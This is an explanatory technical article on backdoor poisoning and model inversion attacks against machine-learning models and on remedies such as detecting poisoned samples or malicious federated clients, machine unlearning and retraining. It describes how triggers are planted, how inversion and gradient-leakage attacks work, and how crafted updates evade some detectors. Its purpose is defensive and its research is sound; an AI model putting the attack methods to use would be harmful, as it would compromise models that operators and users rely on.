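# Removing harmful training data and retraining as remedies for backdoors and model inversion in deployed models

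## Backdoors, model inversion and what it means to remove data

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the model on many examples, measures the error of each answer and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The finished model therefore depends on its training examples, which creates two security problems. An attacker who can insert altered examples into the training data can plant a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose whenever the input contains a certain pattern. An attacker with access only to the finished model can sometimes use it to infer features of the training data, which is called model inversion.

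Removing training data is an obvious response to both backdoors and model inversion, but it suits one much better than the other. Machine unlearning, the field that studies such removal, owes much of its growth to privacy law, especially the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work since 2015, lists removing poisoned data among the field's uses, alongside handling the deletion requests that gave rise to the field.

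### How poisoned samples create a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard small example of a backdoor. Its model sorts 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits into ten classes, 0 to 9. The network has two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and two further layers, which use those patterns to choose a digit. Trained on clean data, it classifies 99.5% of test images correctly.

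The attacker in this experiment changes the training data but not the design of the network, although in some runs Gu and colleagues also had to adjust settings such as the step size. He copies randomly chosen training images, brightens a single pixel or a small group of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, gives the copy a label of his choice and adds it to the training set. The bright corner is the trigger, and the relabelled copies are the poisoned samples. The corner is always dark in ordinary images from this collection, so the trigger never occurs by accident.

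Training then proceeds as usual. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the total loss, a measure of error, as small as possible over all training pairs of an image $x$ and a label $y$:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta}(x), y)$$

The training loss now includes images whose labels make sense only if the corner matters. A network that classifies the digit when the corner is dark and outputs the attacker's label when it is bright achieves a lower loss than one that ignores the corner. Training does not distinguish this rule from any other regularity in the data. When Gu and colleagues examined the first layer of the poisoned network, they found filters that seemed to respond only to the trigger.

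Two measurements describe such a model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary test images without the trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images that get the attacker's chosen answer, leaving out images that belong to that class anyway:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class}}{\text{all triggered inputs from other classes}}$$

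Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify every digit carrying the trigger as a 5. A tester stamps the trigger on 1,000 images, 100 of which show a 5, and excludes those 100 because a model without a backdoor would also classify them as 5. If the model classifies 891 of the remaining 900 as 5, the attack success rate (ASR) is 99%.

In one version of the attack, Gu and colleagues trained a network to read each triggered digit as the next one up. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without poisoned images, and it assigned the attacker's label to more than 99% of triggered images. (They report this as a "backdoor error" of 0.56%, the share of triggered images that did not get the attacker's label.) They also tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, and clean error never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. An operator who checks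 only clean accuracy would have accepted all of these models. Poisoned images making up 10% of the training set were enough for the attack to succeed. Larger shares made the backdoor more reliable but began to reduce accuracy on clean images.

The same method worked on photographs of American road signs. The poisoned detector classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a small sticker on them. Gu and colleagues also tested the attack physically by putting a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

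Attackers do not always need false labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters images but does not control their labels. These attacks are more realistic but typically need more poisoned samples. A search for mislabelled images will not detect these attacks.

### How model inversion works

Inversion needs no access to the training process at all. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematic comparison of ten attacks of this family, set out the basic procedure. The attacker chooses a class, say one person's name in a face-recognition model, and starts from some initial image, which can be noise. He runs the model on the image and notes how probable it considers the chosen class. Then he computes how a small change in each pixel would alter that probability, moves the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats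 until the score is high. In symbols, he solves

$$\min_{x} \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta}(x), y)$$

This is almost the formula for training, except that the image changes instead of the weights.

The original attack of this kind on face recognition needed white-box access, meaning the weights themselves, and it settled on whatever high-scoring image lay close to the starting point. In a space of many thousands of pixel values that image is often a smudge. Successes had in fact come only on simple models such as linear and logistic regression, as Jia wrote in *The Secret Revealer*, and attempts on even small neural networks had not produced convincing pictures. The remedy that paper proposed was to search among plausible images only. The attacker trains a generator $G$ on public pictures, for instance of faces, so that it turns any list of numbers $w$ into a realistic face, and then searches over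 $w$ instead of over pixels. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, write the current form of the attack as

$$w^{*} = \arg\min_{w} \left( -\log P_T(y \mid G(w)) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}(w) \right)$$

where $P_T(y \mid G(w))$ is the probability that the target model $T$ gives to class $y$, and the second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises images that look unnatural. Later attacks dispense with the weights. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses*, list several that need only the model's answers to queries, including one that works from the predicted label alone with no confidence score attached.

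Model inversion usually produces a typical member of a class. NIST states that it produces images similar in meaning to those in the training set but cannot directly reconstruct the training data. A typical image of the digit 3 identifies nobody, but where each class is one person, the image may be recognisable as that person.

A reconstruction can score highly without resembling its target. Papers on recent attacks report success rates above 90%, but success is usually measured by giving the reconstruction to a second classifier trained on the same private data and checking whether it identifies the right person. Ho and colleagues gave such classifiers reconstructions that did not resemble the target. In an attack on a model trained on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, one classifier identified 89% of these reconstructions as the target and another identified 74%. For ordinary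 photographs of unrelated people, both rates were below 1%. Many published success rates are therefore too high, and evaluating whether a remedy has reduced inversion requires looking at the images as well as the scores.

### Attacks that are easily confused with inversion

Researchers use the term "model inversion" loosely. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses it for the recovery of training data or representative features from outputs, gradients or embeddings, which includes nearly everything an attacker might reconstruct. NIST's narrower sense is more useful to an operator choosing a remedy, because the attacks covered by the broad sense expose different things.

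In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether it was in the training set. Wen and colleagues call this a decision problem and reconstruction a search problem. Because training lowers the loss on the training examples, a simple attack is to guess "yes" whenever the loss on a record falls below a threshold. The answer alone can do harm. For example, if the model was trained on data from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

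Verbatim extraction concerns generative models, including the language models behind chatbots. The attacker gets the model to output an exact training example it has memorised, such as a passage of text. The taxonomy in *Securing AI Systems* (2025) separates this from inversion, which yields representative samples of a class. The distinction matters for deletion because an extracted passage points to a particular document, whereas an inverted face may draw on every photograph of that person.

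Another attack reconstructs data from the messages that participants exchange during federated learning.

### One round of federated learning

Federated learning trains one shared model across many devices or organisations, the clients, which keep their data to themselves. Google uses it for next-word prediction in its phone keyboard, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk, according to Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*. Their description of a single round runs as follows. A server broadcasts the current global model, with weights $w_t$, to the clients. Each client $i$ trains that model on its own local data $D_i$ and reports back a client update $g_t^i$, the change that its data calls for. The server then combines the updates and applies the result to the global model. FedAvg, the best-known rule for combining them, takes an average in which each client counts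 in proportion to the size of its data:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{|D|} \, g_t^i$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients, $|D_i|$ is the number of examples client $i$ holds, $|D|$ is the total over all clients, and $\eta$ is the step size. If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, their updates have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

A malicious client can plant a backdoor much as the attacker on the digit classifier did, by adding triggered and relabelled copies to its local data. It can also multiply its update by a large factor before sending it. If the smallest of the three clients above multiplies its update by ten, that update enters the sum with an effective weight of 1.0, more than the other two together. The server sees only the updates, never the poisoned samples, so it can exclude only whole clients. Excluding a client from future rounds does not remove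 its earlier updates from $w_t$. NIST notes that most backdoors planted this way fade once the compromised clients stop taking part regularly, though attackers can make them last longer by placing them in weights that the model otherwise uses little.

The updates are also a privacy risk. Someone who intercepts $g_t^i$ can make up a dummy image and a dummy label, compute the update they would have produced, and adjust both until it matches the real one:

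$$\min_{x',\,y'} \left\| \frac{\partial \ell(F(x', W), y')}{\partial W} - \nabla W \right\|^2$$

where $\nabla W$ is the intercepted update, $F$ is the model with weights $W$, $\ell$ is the loss, and $x'$ and $y'$ are the dummy image and label. As the two updates converge, the dummy image comes to resemble the client's real one. Yang and colleagues class this as a form of model inversion, but the attacker here works from a message sent during training and recovers individual samples, not a class type. Repairing the finished model does nothing about an update that someone has already copied.

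### Why deleting a file does not change the model

A model doesn't use its training files after training ends. During training, each example changed the weights slightly, and later examples changed them further. The contributions are therefore mixed together, and no weight or group of weights belongs to a given example as a database row would. If an operator erases every copy of the poisoned digits, the deployed classifier will still misread triggered images. Li and colleagues make the same point about personal data, calling the deletion of raw records from back-end databases "relatively meaningless" on its own.

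Deletion should yield the model that training would have produced if the removed data had never been included. Let $D$ be the original training data, $D_u$ the part to be removed, $D_r$ the remaining data, and $A$ the training algorithm. The deployed model is $A(D)$, and the desired model is $A(D_r)$.

The same comparison, with and without, gives a measure of how far a model depends on one sample. Wen and colleagues quote a definition of memorisation due to Feldman:

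$$\text{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus i)}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

This is the chance that a model trained on all the data gives sample $i$ its training label, minus the chance that a model trained without sample $i$ does so. A value near one means that the model gets the sample right only because it was trained on it. In the poisoned digits example, a model trained without one of the several thousand poisoned copies still learns the rule from the rest. Each copy therefore scores close to zero even though together they are the whole cause of the backdoor, so the copies have to be removed as a group.

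### The remedies

Retraining from scratch produces $A(D_r)$ directly. The operator discards the old weights and trains a newly initialized model on the remaining data. In the federated case, the server does the same with the remaining clients, all of which must take part in training again. This may require more resources than phones and small devices have.

Exact unlearning aims at the same result with less computation. NIST counts restarting from a saved checkpoint as exact unlearning, though this is sound only if the checkpoint predates the first use of the removed data. The operator can also split the training data among several smaller models from the outset, then retrain only the model that used a deleted sample. Approximate unlearning instead changes the existing weights so that the model behaves as if $D_u$ had not been used, which takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees.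 Li and colleagues hold that both kinds should produce a model indistinguishable from the retrained one. Exact methods meet this standard by construction, while approximate methods must be shown to come close.

Other repairs change the model directly and do not need a list of samples to remove. Pruning deletes or silences the neurons or weights that seem to carry the unwanted behaviour. There is some reason to expect such neurons to exist, because Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the road-sign detector that became active only when the trigger was present. Fine-tuning, unlike retraining from scratch, continues training from the existing weights on data believed to be clean, in the hope that the backdoor fades. Gu and colleagues took their poisoned American detector, kept its convolutional layers and retrained the remaining layers on clean Swedish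 signs. The backdoor partly survived in the layers they kept. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones, whereas a network derived from a clean American detector lost only 2.5 points when the trigger appeared.

A detection-only approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and flags or blocks suspicious inputs or clients. The backdoor remains, so safety depends on the filter catching every trigger.

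### What counts as a harmful sample

The harmful samples behind a backdoor teach the model a false association that the operator never wanted, and a model trained without any of them should not learn it. Removing them and retraining can therefore eliminate the backdoor with little or no loss of ordinary performance, provided that the operator has the samples and can find them. The operator may not have them. As Gu and colleagues point out, an attacker who supplies a finished model can set its weights by hand, in which case the buyer has no poisoned file to delete.

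Model inversion usually involves no bad data that an operator could remove. The photographs behind a reconstructed face are genuine, correctly labelled and in the training set for a good reason, and the people in them are the ones the attack harms. If the model has learned a person's face from fifty photographs, deleting one leaves forty-nine that support much the same reconstruction. Deleting all fifty and retraining should prevent the reconstruction, but the model will then no longer recognise that person, even though doing so may have been its purpose, and everyone else in the training set will be as exposed as before. Li and colleagues list inversion among the attacks that unlearning the victim's data can mitigate, but their claim covers only the people whose data the operator removes, and only experiments that attack the model again after removal can show how far it holds for them.

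## From a suspicious input or client to a list of what to remove

Removing poisoned samples and retraining works only if the operator knows which samples are poisoned. Usually the operator starts with a single clue: a user reports a strange classification, an engineer notices a mislabelled picture, or a server receives an update unlike the others. From that clue, the operator has to produce a removal list, the set of samples or clients to exclude. Model inversion rarely requires such a search, so the methods below all concern backdoors.

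### Starting from a suspicious training sample

Suppose an engineer finds a photograph of an aeroplane labelled "bird", with an out-of-place grey pixel near the bottom right. She also needs to remove the other poisoned images. She could search the training set for the same pixel, but this works only if the trigger is visible and identical in every poisoned image. Two methods from 2018 instead compare the trained network's internal representations of the images. Each layer of the network turns an image into a list of numbers. The numbers from the later layers, called the image's representation, reflect the features that the network uses to choose a class.

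Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger leaves a strong mark on these representations. The trigger is enough to settle the label, so training amplifies the features that detect it, and the poisoned samples end up some distance from the clean samples that share their label. The method takes one label at a time. It collects the representation $R(x_i)$ of every sample with that label, subtracts the average $\hat{R}$, and finds the direction $v$ along which the results vary most. Each sample's outlier score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

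$$\tau_i = \left( (R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v \right)^2$$

The operator deletes the samples with the highest scores and retrains from scratch.

The aeroplane comes from their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Adding the poisoned aeroplanes moved the average representation of the bird class by only about 6 units, compared with its length of 79. The largest singular value, which measures the spread along the main direction, grew far more, from 1,194 to 1,613. The same calculation could not detect the poison when applied to the raw pixels.

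Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method works. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of poisoned samples within the label, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the average representations of the clean and poisoned samples, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The main direction separates the two groups, with few errors, if

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

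To meet the condition, the averages must lie at least 7.7$\sigma$ apart with 10% poison and 24.5$\sigma$ apart with 1%. The method can still succeed when the condition fails, but the formula shows why sparse poison is harder to find.

In tests with 250 or 500 poisoned images aimed at one class, a single pass often removed all of them. The worst of the main results was for an attack on the bird class, where the pass identified 77% of the 250 poisoned images and left 57 in the training set. After retraining, the attack success rate (ASR) was still only 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data. This backdoor was also the weakest, with an ASR of 74% before removal, whereas all poisoned images were removed for backdoors with an ASR above 99%. A trigger that the network has only partly learned probably produces a weaker signal for detection.

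The cut-off is a weakness because the operator has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples per label, and the method deletes 1.5 times that number from every label, including those nobody attacked. With a limit of 250 on CIFAR-10, it deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes. If the attacker poisoned 250 images, at least 3,500 of the 3,750 deleted images are clean. Recent papers still use the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, where attacks reached an ASR of 100% with 1% of the data poisoned, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses it in federated learning.

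Activation clustering, the other method, looks for a separate group of samples. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) record the output of the last hidden layer for every training sample, separate these records by label and compress each one to ten numbers. They then use k-means, a clustering algorithm, to split each label's records into two groups. When 10% of the samples in each class of handwritten digits were poisoned, this correctly identified 99.97% of samples as clean or poisoned, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images.

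K-means returns two clusters even when a class is clean, so the operator still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The simplest check is to compare their sizes. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while in poisoned classes the smaller cluster held nearly all the poison and little else. But a class of traffic warning signs with 30% poison split 71 to 29, much like a clean class. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated two clusters are, was 0.09 for that class both with and without poison, so it failed there too.

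For a more reliable check, the operator trains a new model without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the excluded samples. The new model mostly gives clean samples their existing labels but tends to assign poisoned samples to their true class, so it classifies a triggered stop sign labelled "speed limit" as a stop sign. Chen and colleagues divide the number of samples classified under their existing label by the number assigned to the most common other class, and treat a ratio below one as a sign of poison. In their tests, poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5.

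An engineer with one suspicious photograph can find the cluster that contains it and inspect the rest of that cluster. In a set of film reviews labelled negative, the smaller cluster held 479 reviews whose most prominent words included "good", "fun" and the trigger, "travelerthehorse". Anyone reading a few of them would see that positive reviews containing the trigger had been labelled negative.

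These results come from attacks in which poison made up at least 5% of the target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) warns that images with subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel on CIFAR-10, may not separate well from clean ones, although Tran and colleagues did remove some backdoors of that kind. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to backdoors found in models that nobody had attacked. Silhouette scores overlapped between clean sets and sets containing triggered images, and many clean sets scored higher.

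### Starting from a strange output

Suppose instead that a deployed model has read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The operator has the photograph and the wrong answer but doesn't know the trigger. Influence functions offer a way back to the training data. They estimate how the loss on one prediction would have changed if training had given slightly more weight to one training sample. Let $z_{te}$ be the affected input paired with the model's wrong answer, $z_{tr}$ a training sample and $\theta^*$ the trained weights. With the sign chosen so that a high score marks a sample that pushed the model towards the wrong answer, the influence is

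$$\text{Infl}(z_{tr}, z_{te}) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{te}, \theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{tr}, \theta^*)$$

Each gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ measures how the loss on one example changes with each weight, and $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, corrects for the curvature of the loss. The score is high when the weight changes that reduce the loss on the training sample also make the wrong answer more likely.

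Removing the highest-scoring samples seems the obvious next step, but Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, found that it often fails in deep networks. Their method measures how the scores change when the affected input changes. It pairs the image with a random label, distorts the image by blurring, rotating or recolouring it, and computes the influence of every training sample again. For a transformation $g_j$, the change is

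$$\Delta\text{Infl}(i, j) = \text{Infl}(z_{tr}^i, g_j(z_{te})) - \text{Infl}(z_{tr}^i, z_{te})$$

The new label and the distortion break the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen label, so the influence of poisoned samples should drop sharply. The influence of most clean samples changes little or in no consistent direction. Because any single transformation also lowers the influence of some clean samples, Δ-Influence applies several and flags a sample only if its score falls past a threshold in nearly all of them. The method needs one affected test example but no description of the attack.

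The main experiments tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, each of which has 50,000 training images. The first attack added a small patch to images and gave them a false label, as in the digit attack of Gu and colleagues. The second, a frequency trigger, spread an imperceptible pattern over the whole image and also used a false label. The third, Witches' Brew, was a clean-label attack that altered images imperceptibly. Poisoned images made up 0.25% to 1% of the training data.

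Li and colleagues compared five other detectors: spectral signatures, activation clustering, a classifier that detects artefacts in an image's frequency spectrum, and two influence-estimation methods, EK-FAC and TRAK. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the six combinations of attack and dataset. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned.

| Detector | Identified fraction | Precision |
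|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 35.2–96.8% | 0.3–3.6% |
| Activation clustering | 55.2–100% | 0.3–2.2% |
| Frequency-based detection | 2.4–93.6% | 0.1–10.2% |
| TRAK | 48.0–100% | 0.2–1.9% |
| EK-FAC | 17.4–100% | 0.4–3.2% |
| Δ-Influence | 19.4–100% | 2.1–37.3% |

After retraining without the flagged samples, Δ-Influence brought the ASR below 5% in all six cases. Activation clustering and EK-FAC, the next best, did so in three. For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-100, activation clustering and Δ-Influence both found all 125 poisoned images, but their precision of 0.6% and 2.9% implies that they flagged roughly 21,000 and 4,300 images respectively. Activation clustering therefore marked about two fifths of the training set for removal, although its results on heavily poisoned digits were near-perfect.

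Δ-Influence's lowest identified fraction was still enough to remove the attack. On CIFAR-10 it found only 19.4% of the Witches' Brew samples, but retraining without the flagged images reduced the ASR from 100% to zero. When the team removed the other 80.6% instead, the ASR stayed at 100%. The attack evidently depended mostly on a few samples. For the frequency trigger, by contrast, recovery required removing nearly all the poison.

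Collecting more than one affected input helps. Li and colleagues repeated the patch attack on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, with 858 poisoned images. The precision of Δ-Influence rose from 49.0% with one affected input to 66.7% with five, and using ten barely improved it further.

Tracing from a known poisoned training sample, rather than from the wrong prediction, was unreliable for Witches' Brew. It worked on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it found only 8.4% of the poison and the attack success rate remained 100%. The poisoned samples are more strongly linked to the wrong prediction than to each other.

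Δ-Influence also requires the operator to choose settings, including the threshold and the number of transformations a sample may survive. Li and colleagues tuned the detectors by measuring detection accuracy and false alarms on a validation set. An operator who doesn't yet know any poisoned samples would have trouble doing the same, so the published figures may be somewhat optimistic for a first investigation.

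### Starting from a suspicious client

In federated learning the removal list contains clients. A strange output can also lead to them if the server kept records during training. FLForensics, a method that Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, propose, uses saved copies of the global model $w_t$ and of each client update $g_t^{(i)}$. It estimates how much client $i$ contributed to the wrong answer $y$ on input $x$ by adding up, over the saved rounds $\Omega$ in which that client took part,

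$$s_i = -\sum_{t \in \Omega} \alpha_t \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^\top g_t^{(i)}$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the step size. A client scores highly if its updates repeatedly lowered the loss on the wrong answer.

Some honest clients also score highly. If the attacker's target label is "cat", a client with thousands of cat photographs pushes the model towards "cat" on almost any input. Jia and colleagues therefore compute a second score with a random input in place of $x$. The honest client scores highly on both, while a malicious client should score highly only on the triggered input. On CIFAR-10, with 80 honest and 20 malicious clients, the first score alone wrongly flagged nine or ten honest clients. Using both scores, the method wrongly flagged none and missed at most two malicious clients. Across five datasets and three attacks, it wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of honest clients.

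The records for CIFAR-10 took up 15.2 gigabytes, which a data centre can easily store, but the server must have started saving them before anything went wrong. The suspicious input must also be part of the attack. When Jia and colleagues used a trigger so small that the backdoor did not work, the method flagged ten honest clients and missed all 20 malicious ones. They suggest first checking whether the two scores differ. If the scores are similar in every suspicious group of clients, the output was probably an ordinary mistake.

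A server may also suspect a client before any bad output appears. *FLDetector* (2022) checks whether each client's updates are consistent over time. An honest client computes its updates by the same procedure in every round, so its past updates help to predict the next one. The server predicts each client's update, measures how far the received update differs from the prediction, and combines these differences over several rounds into a score. It then clusters the clients by score and treats the group with the higher scores as malicious.

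The method relies on attackers departing from the normal training procedure, so a client that poisons its own data and then trains normally can look as consistent as an honest one. Jia and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with *FLDetector*, tested the method on clients with differing data. In one attack, malicious clients trained on copies of their data with a trigger added and did not amplify their updates. On handwritten digits, the method caught 19 of 20 malicious clients and wrongly flagged three of 80 honest ones, but on CIFAR-10 it caught only three malicious clients and flagged 43 honest ones. In another attack, malicious clients crafted their updates to avoid detection, and on three of the five datasets the method flagged every honest client and cleared every malicious one. Its scores separated the two groups perfectly in those cases, but it labeled the wrong group malicious,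 perhaps because the crafted updates were more regular than the honest ones.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often misclassify honest clients as malicious, especially when some attackers plant a backdoor while others try to lower the model's overall accuracy.

Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, test each client's model directly. Their detector, SURA, needs ten labelled clean images on the server. In each round, it builds a model from the client's update, mixed with a little of the average update. It then trains this model for twelve passes to raise its loss on the ten images. A backdoored model's loss tends to rise more than a clean model's, so SURA rejects updates whose rise is too far above the median for the round.

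Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the values passing through them. The deliberate unlearning changes these averages as well as the weights, and the final loss mixes the two effects. SURA restores the original averages before measuring the loss. In a matched comparison, this reduced the mean ASR from 29.0% to 0.83%.

In the main test, 20 clients, four of them malicious, trained a model on CIFAR-100 for 100 rounds. Across six attacks, the mean attack success rate (ASR) was 99.32% with no defence, 0.53% with SURA and 0.29% when the server was told which clients to exclude. SURA rejected 95.2% of malicious updates and 1.65% of honest ones. An earlier unlearning-based detector did about as well with 500 clean images (0.35% ASR) but poorly with ten (80.14%). Clean accuracy was 52.43% with SURA and 53.27% without a defence.

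The method worked less well on CIFAR-10, where the mean ASR was 26.13% with a different network and the same settings. If the attacker obtained the ten images and adapted both the size and the direction of the updates, the ASR rose to 94.91%, so the images have to remain secret.

SURA accepts or rejects updates round by round, and the operator still has to turn those decisions into a list of clients to remove. At the measured rates, a run of 100 rounds would include about 26 rejections of honest updates and 19 acceptances of malicious ones. If the false rejections are spread evenly over the 16 honest clients, each has one or two rejections, while each malicious client has about 95. If they all fall on one honest client with unusual data, that client has 26 and may be mistaken for a malicious one.

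### When poison is rare

Most sample detectors have low precision because poisoned samples make up a tiny fraction of the training set. If 250 of 1,000,000 training samples are poisoned, a detector that flags 90% of the poisoned samples and 1% of the clean ones will flag 225 poisoned samples and about 10,000 clean ones. The removal list then has about 10,200 entries, of which 2.2% are poisoned, and 25 poisoned samples stay in the training set.

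Raising the detection rate would not shorten the list. Finding 99% of the poison would leave only two or three poisoned samples undetected, but the 10,000 false alarms would remain. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would cut them to about 1,000 and raise the precision to 18%. Manual review can also keep clean samples from being removed, but checking the full list at 30 seconds per sample would take about 85 hours, and the reviewer would never see the 25 poisoned samples that the detector missed.

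The operator could also run a second detector with the same error rates. If the two detectors' errors are independent, removing only the samples that both flag reduces false alarms to about 100 but leaves about 47 poisoned samples. Removing every sample that either flags leaves two or three poisoned samples but also discards about 20,000 clean ones. Real detectors are unlikely to be independent. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both read the network's internal representations, so a trigger that changes those representations only slightly may escape both.

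Which of these lists is better depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Missed samples can leave a backdoor working, and the number needed varies greatly between attacks. A missed client can likewise undo the recovery of a federated model. A filter on live inputs may limit the damage while the search continues. If missing poison is the greater danger, the operator should accept a longer list, as long as the remaining data can still train a good model.

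Detectors based on outliers flag whatever is unusual, so the clean samples they remove by mistake aren't spread evenly through the data. Removing 10,000 clean samples evenly from a million would probably do little harm, but if most of them came from one class with 20,000 examples, the retrained model could become much worse at that class. Li and colleagues measured how removing clean images affected overall accuracy on Imagenette. Starting from one affected input, EK-FAC and Δ-Influence both removed at least 99% of the patch attack's poison, but EK-FAC also removed about 3,000 clean images and Δ-Influence about 900. Accuracy after retraining was 68.7% with EK-FAC's list and 79.7% with Δ-Influence's.

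The harm is more concentrated when a client is excluded, because all its data is lost. A hospital that treats a rare disease may look abnormal because no other client has similar patients. Excluding it would remove the model's scarcest training examples, yet overall accuracy might barely change.

### Removing a whole source

An operator who knows where each sample came from can use the flags to identify a malicious source and delete everything it supplied. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker may be a dishonest data curator, a crowdworker or any compromised source, and in such cases the poisoned samples may all come from one place. Suppose the million samples above came from 1,000 contributors with 1,000 samples each, and one contributor supplied all 250 poisoned samples. The detector flags about ten samples from each honest contributor and about 232 from the attacker. Deleting everything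 from the attacker removes all 250 poisoned samples, including the 25 that the detector missed, along with 750 clean ones, whereas deleting every flagged sample would remove about 10,000 clean samples and leave those 25 poisoned ones in place.

The comparison works only if the attacker used few sources. If the attacker had spread the 250 samples over 250 accounts, each account would show about 11 flags instead of ten, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A high count can also have a harmless cause, such as a different camera or an unfamiliar dialect. Before deleting a source, the operator can inspect its flagged samples. The operator can also train a model without that source and check whether it predicts the labels those samples came with, though clean-label poison may pass both checks.

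Removing a whole source makes most sense when it has far more flags than comparable sources and its data is easy to replace. If the source supplies most of the examples of some class, the operator has more reason to review its samples one by one. A federated server cannot review a client's samples without the client's cooperation.

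## Retraining without the flagged data

Once the operator has a removal list, the most direct repair is to retrain the model on the remaining data. This works very well when the list contains nearly all the poisoned samples. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, tested a detector on twelve backdoor attacks against CIFAR-10 and nine of them against CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, another collection of small photographs. On average, the detector found more than 99.5% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones, a better result than many operators will have. Retraining without the flagged samples reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) to below 1% on all three datasets, and accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of what a perfect list would have given. The detector had 30 trusted clean images per class, and each attack targeted a single class.

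### The procedure

The operator first records exactly which samples are on the removal list and leaves the list unchanged until the retrained model has been tested. If the list changes during training, nobody can tell which removals produced the result. The list should include every copy of a flagged sample, because training systems often store resized or cropped versions of an image, which remain after the original is deleted. The flagged samples are worth keeping outside the training set because they make useful test inputs later.

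Fresh random weights are the safest starting point for retraining. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) describe retraining from scratch as the most convincing way to remove a sample's influence from a model when no earlier copy of the weights exists. The whole network has to start from random weights, because many models are built on a network that someone else trained, and that network may itself contain the backdoor. The Swedish road-sign classifier of Gu and colleagues inherited part of its backdoor this way.

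The operator then retrains with the original settings, so that any change in behaviour comes from the missing data or from random variation between training runs. Tests of the retrained model should include the flagged training samples as well as new inputs. Goel and colleagues, whose benchmark is described below, experimented with small numbers of mislabelled images and found that a model could look normal on new images while still misclassifying the mislabelled ones from its training set.

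If the backdoor remains after retraining, some poison has probably stayed in the data, so the operator extends the list of flagged samples and retrains again. A failed round produces new evidence, since influence methods can trace the retrained model's wrong answers to the samples that caused them. But every round requires a full training run, and the early rounds may not weaken the backdoor. Suppose an attacker planted 500 poisoned images and each search finds half of those still in the data. The first three searches leave 250, 125 and about 62 images. If the backdoor disappears only after the operator has removed 80% of the poison, the first two retrained models will be as vulnerable as the original. It is therefore better to keep searching until new methods stop finding poison, and only then retrain.

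### When a checkpoint is safe

Retraining can start from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, to avoid repeating the earlier part of the run. The checkpoint is safe only if it was saved before training used any poisoned sample, including any missing from the removal list.

Training usually takes its data in random order, so checkpoints that predate all the poisoned data are rare. If 1% of the images are poisoned and the batch size is 512, the chance that even the first batch contains no poison is $0.99^{512}$, or about 0.6%. If $m$ poisoned samples are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the first one appears on average after a fraction $1/(m+1)$ of the pass. With 250 poisoned documents, that is 0.4% of the run, so restarting from a checkpoint that predates them all saves almost no computation.

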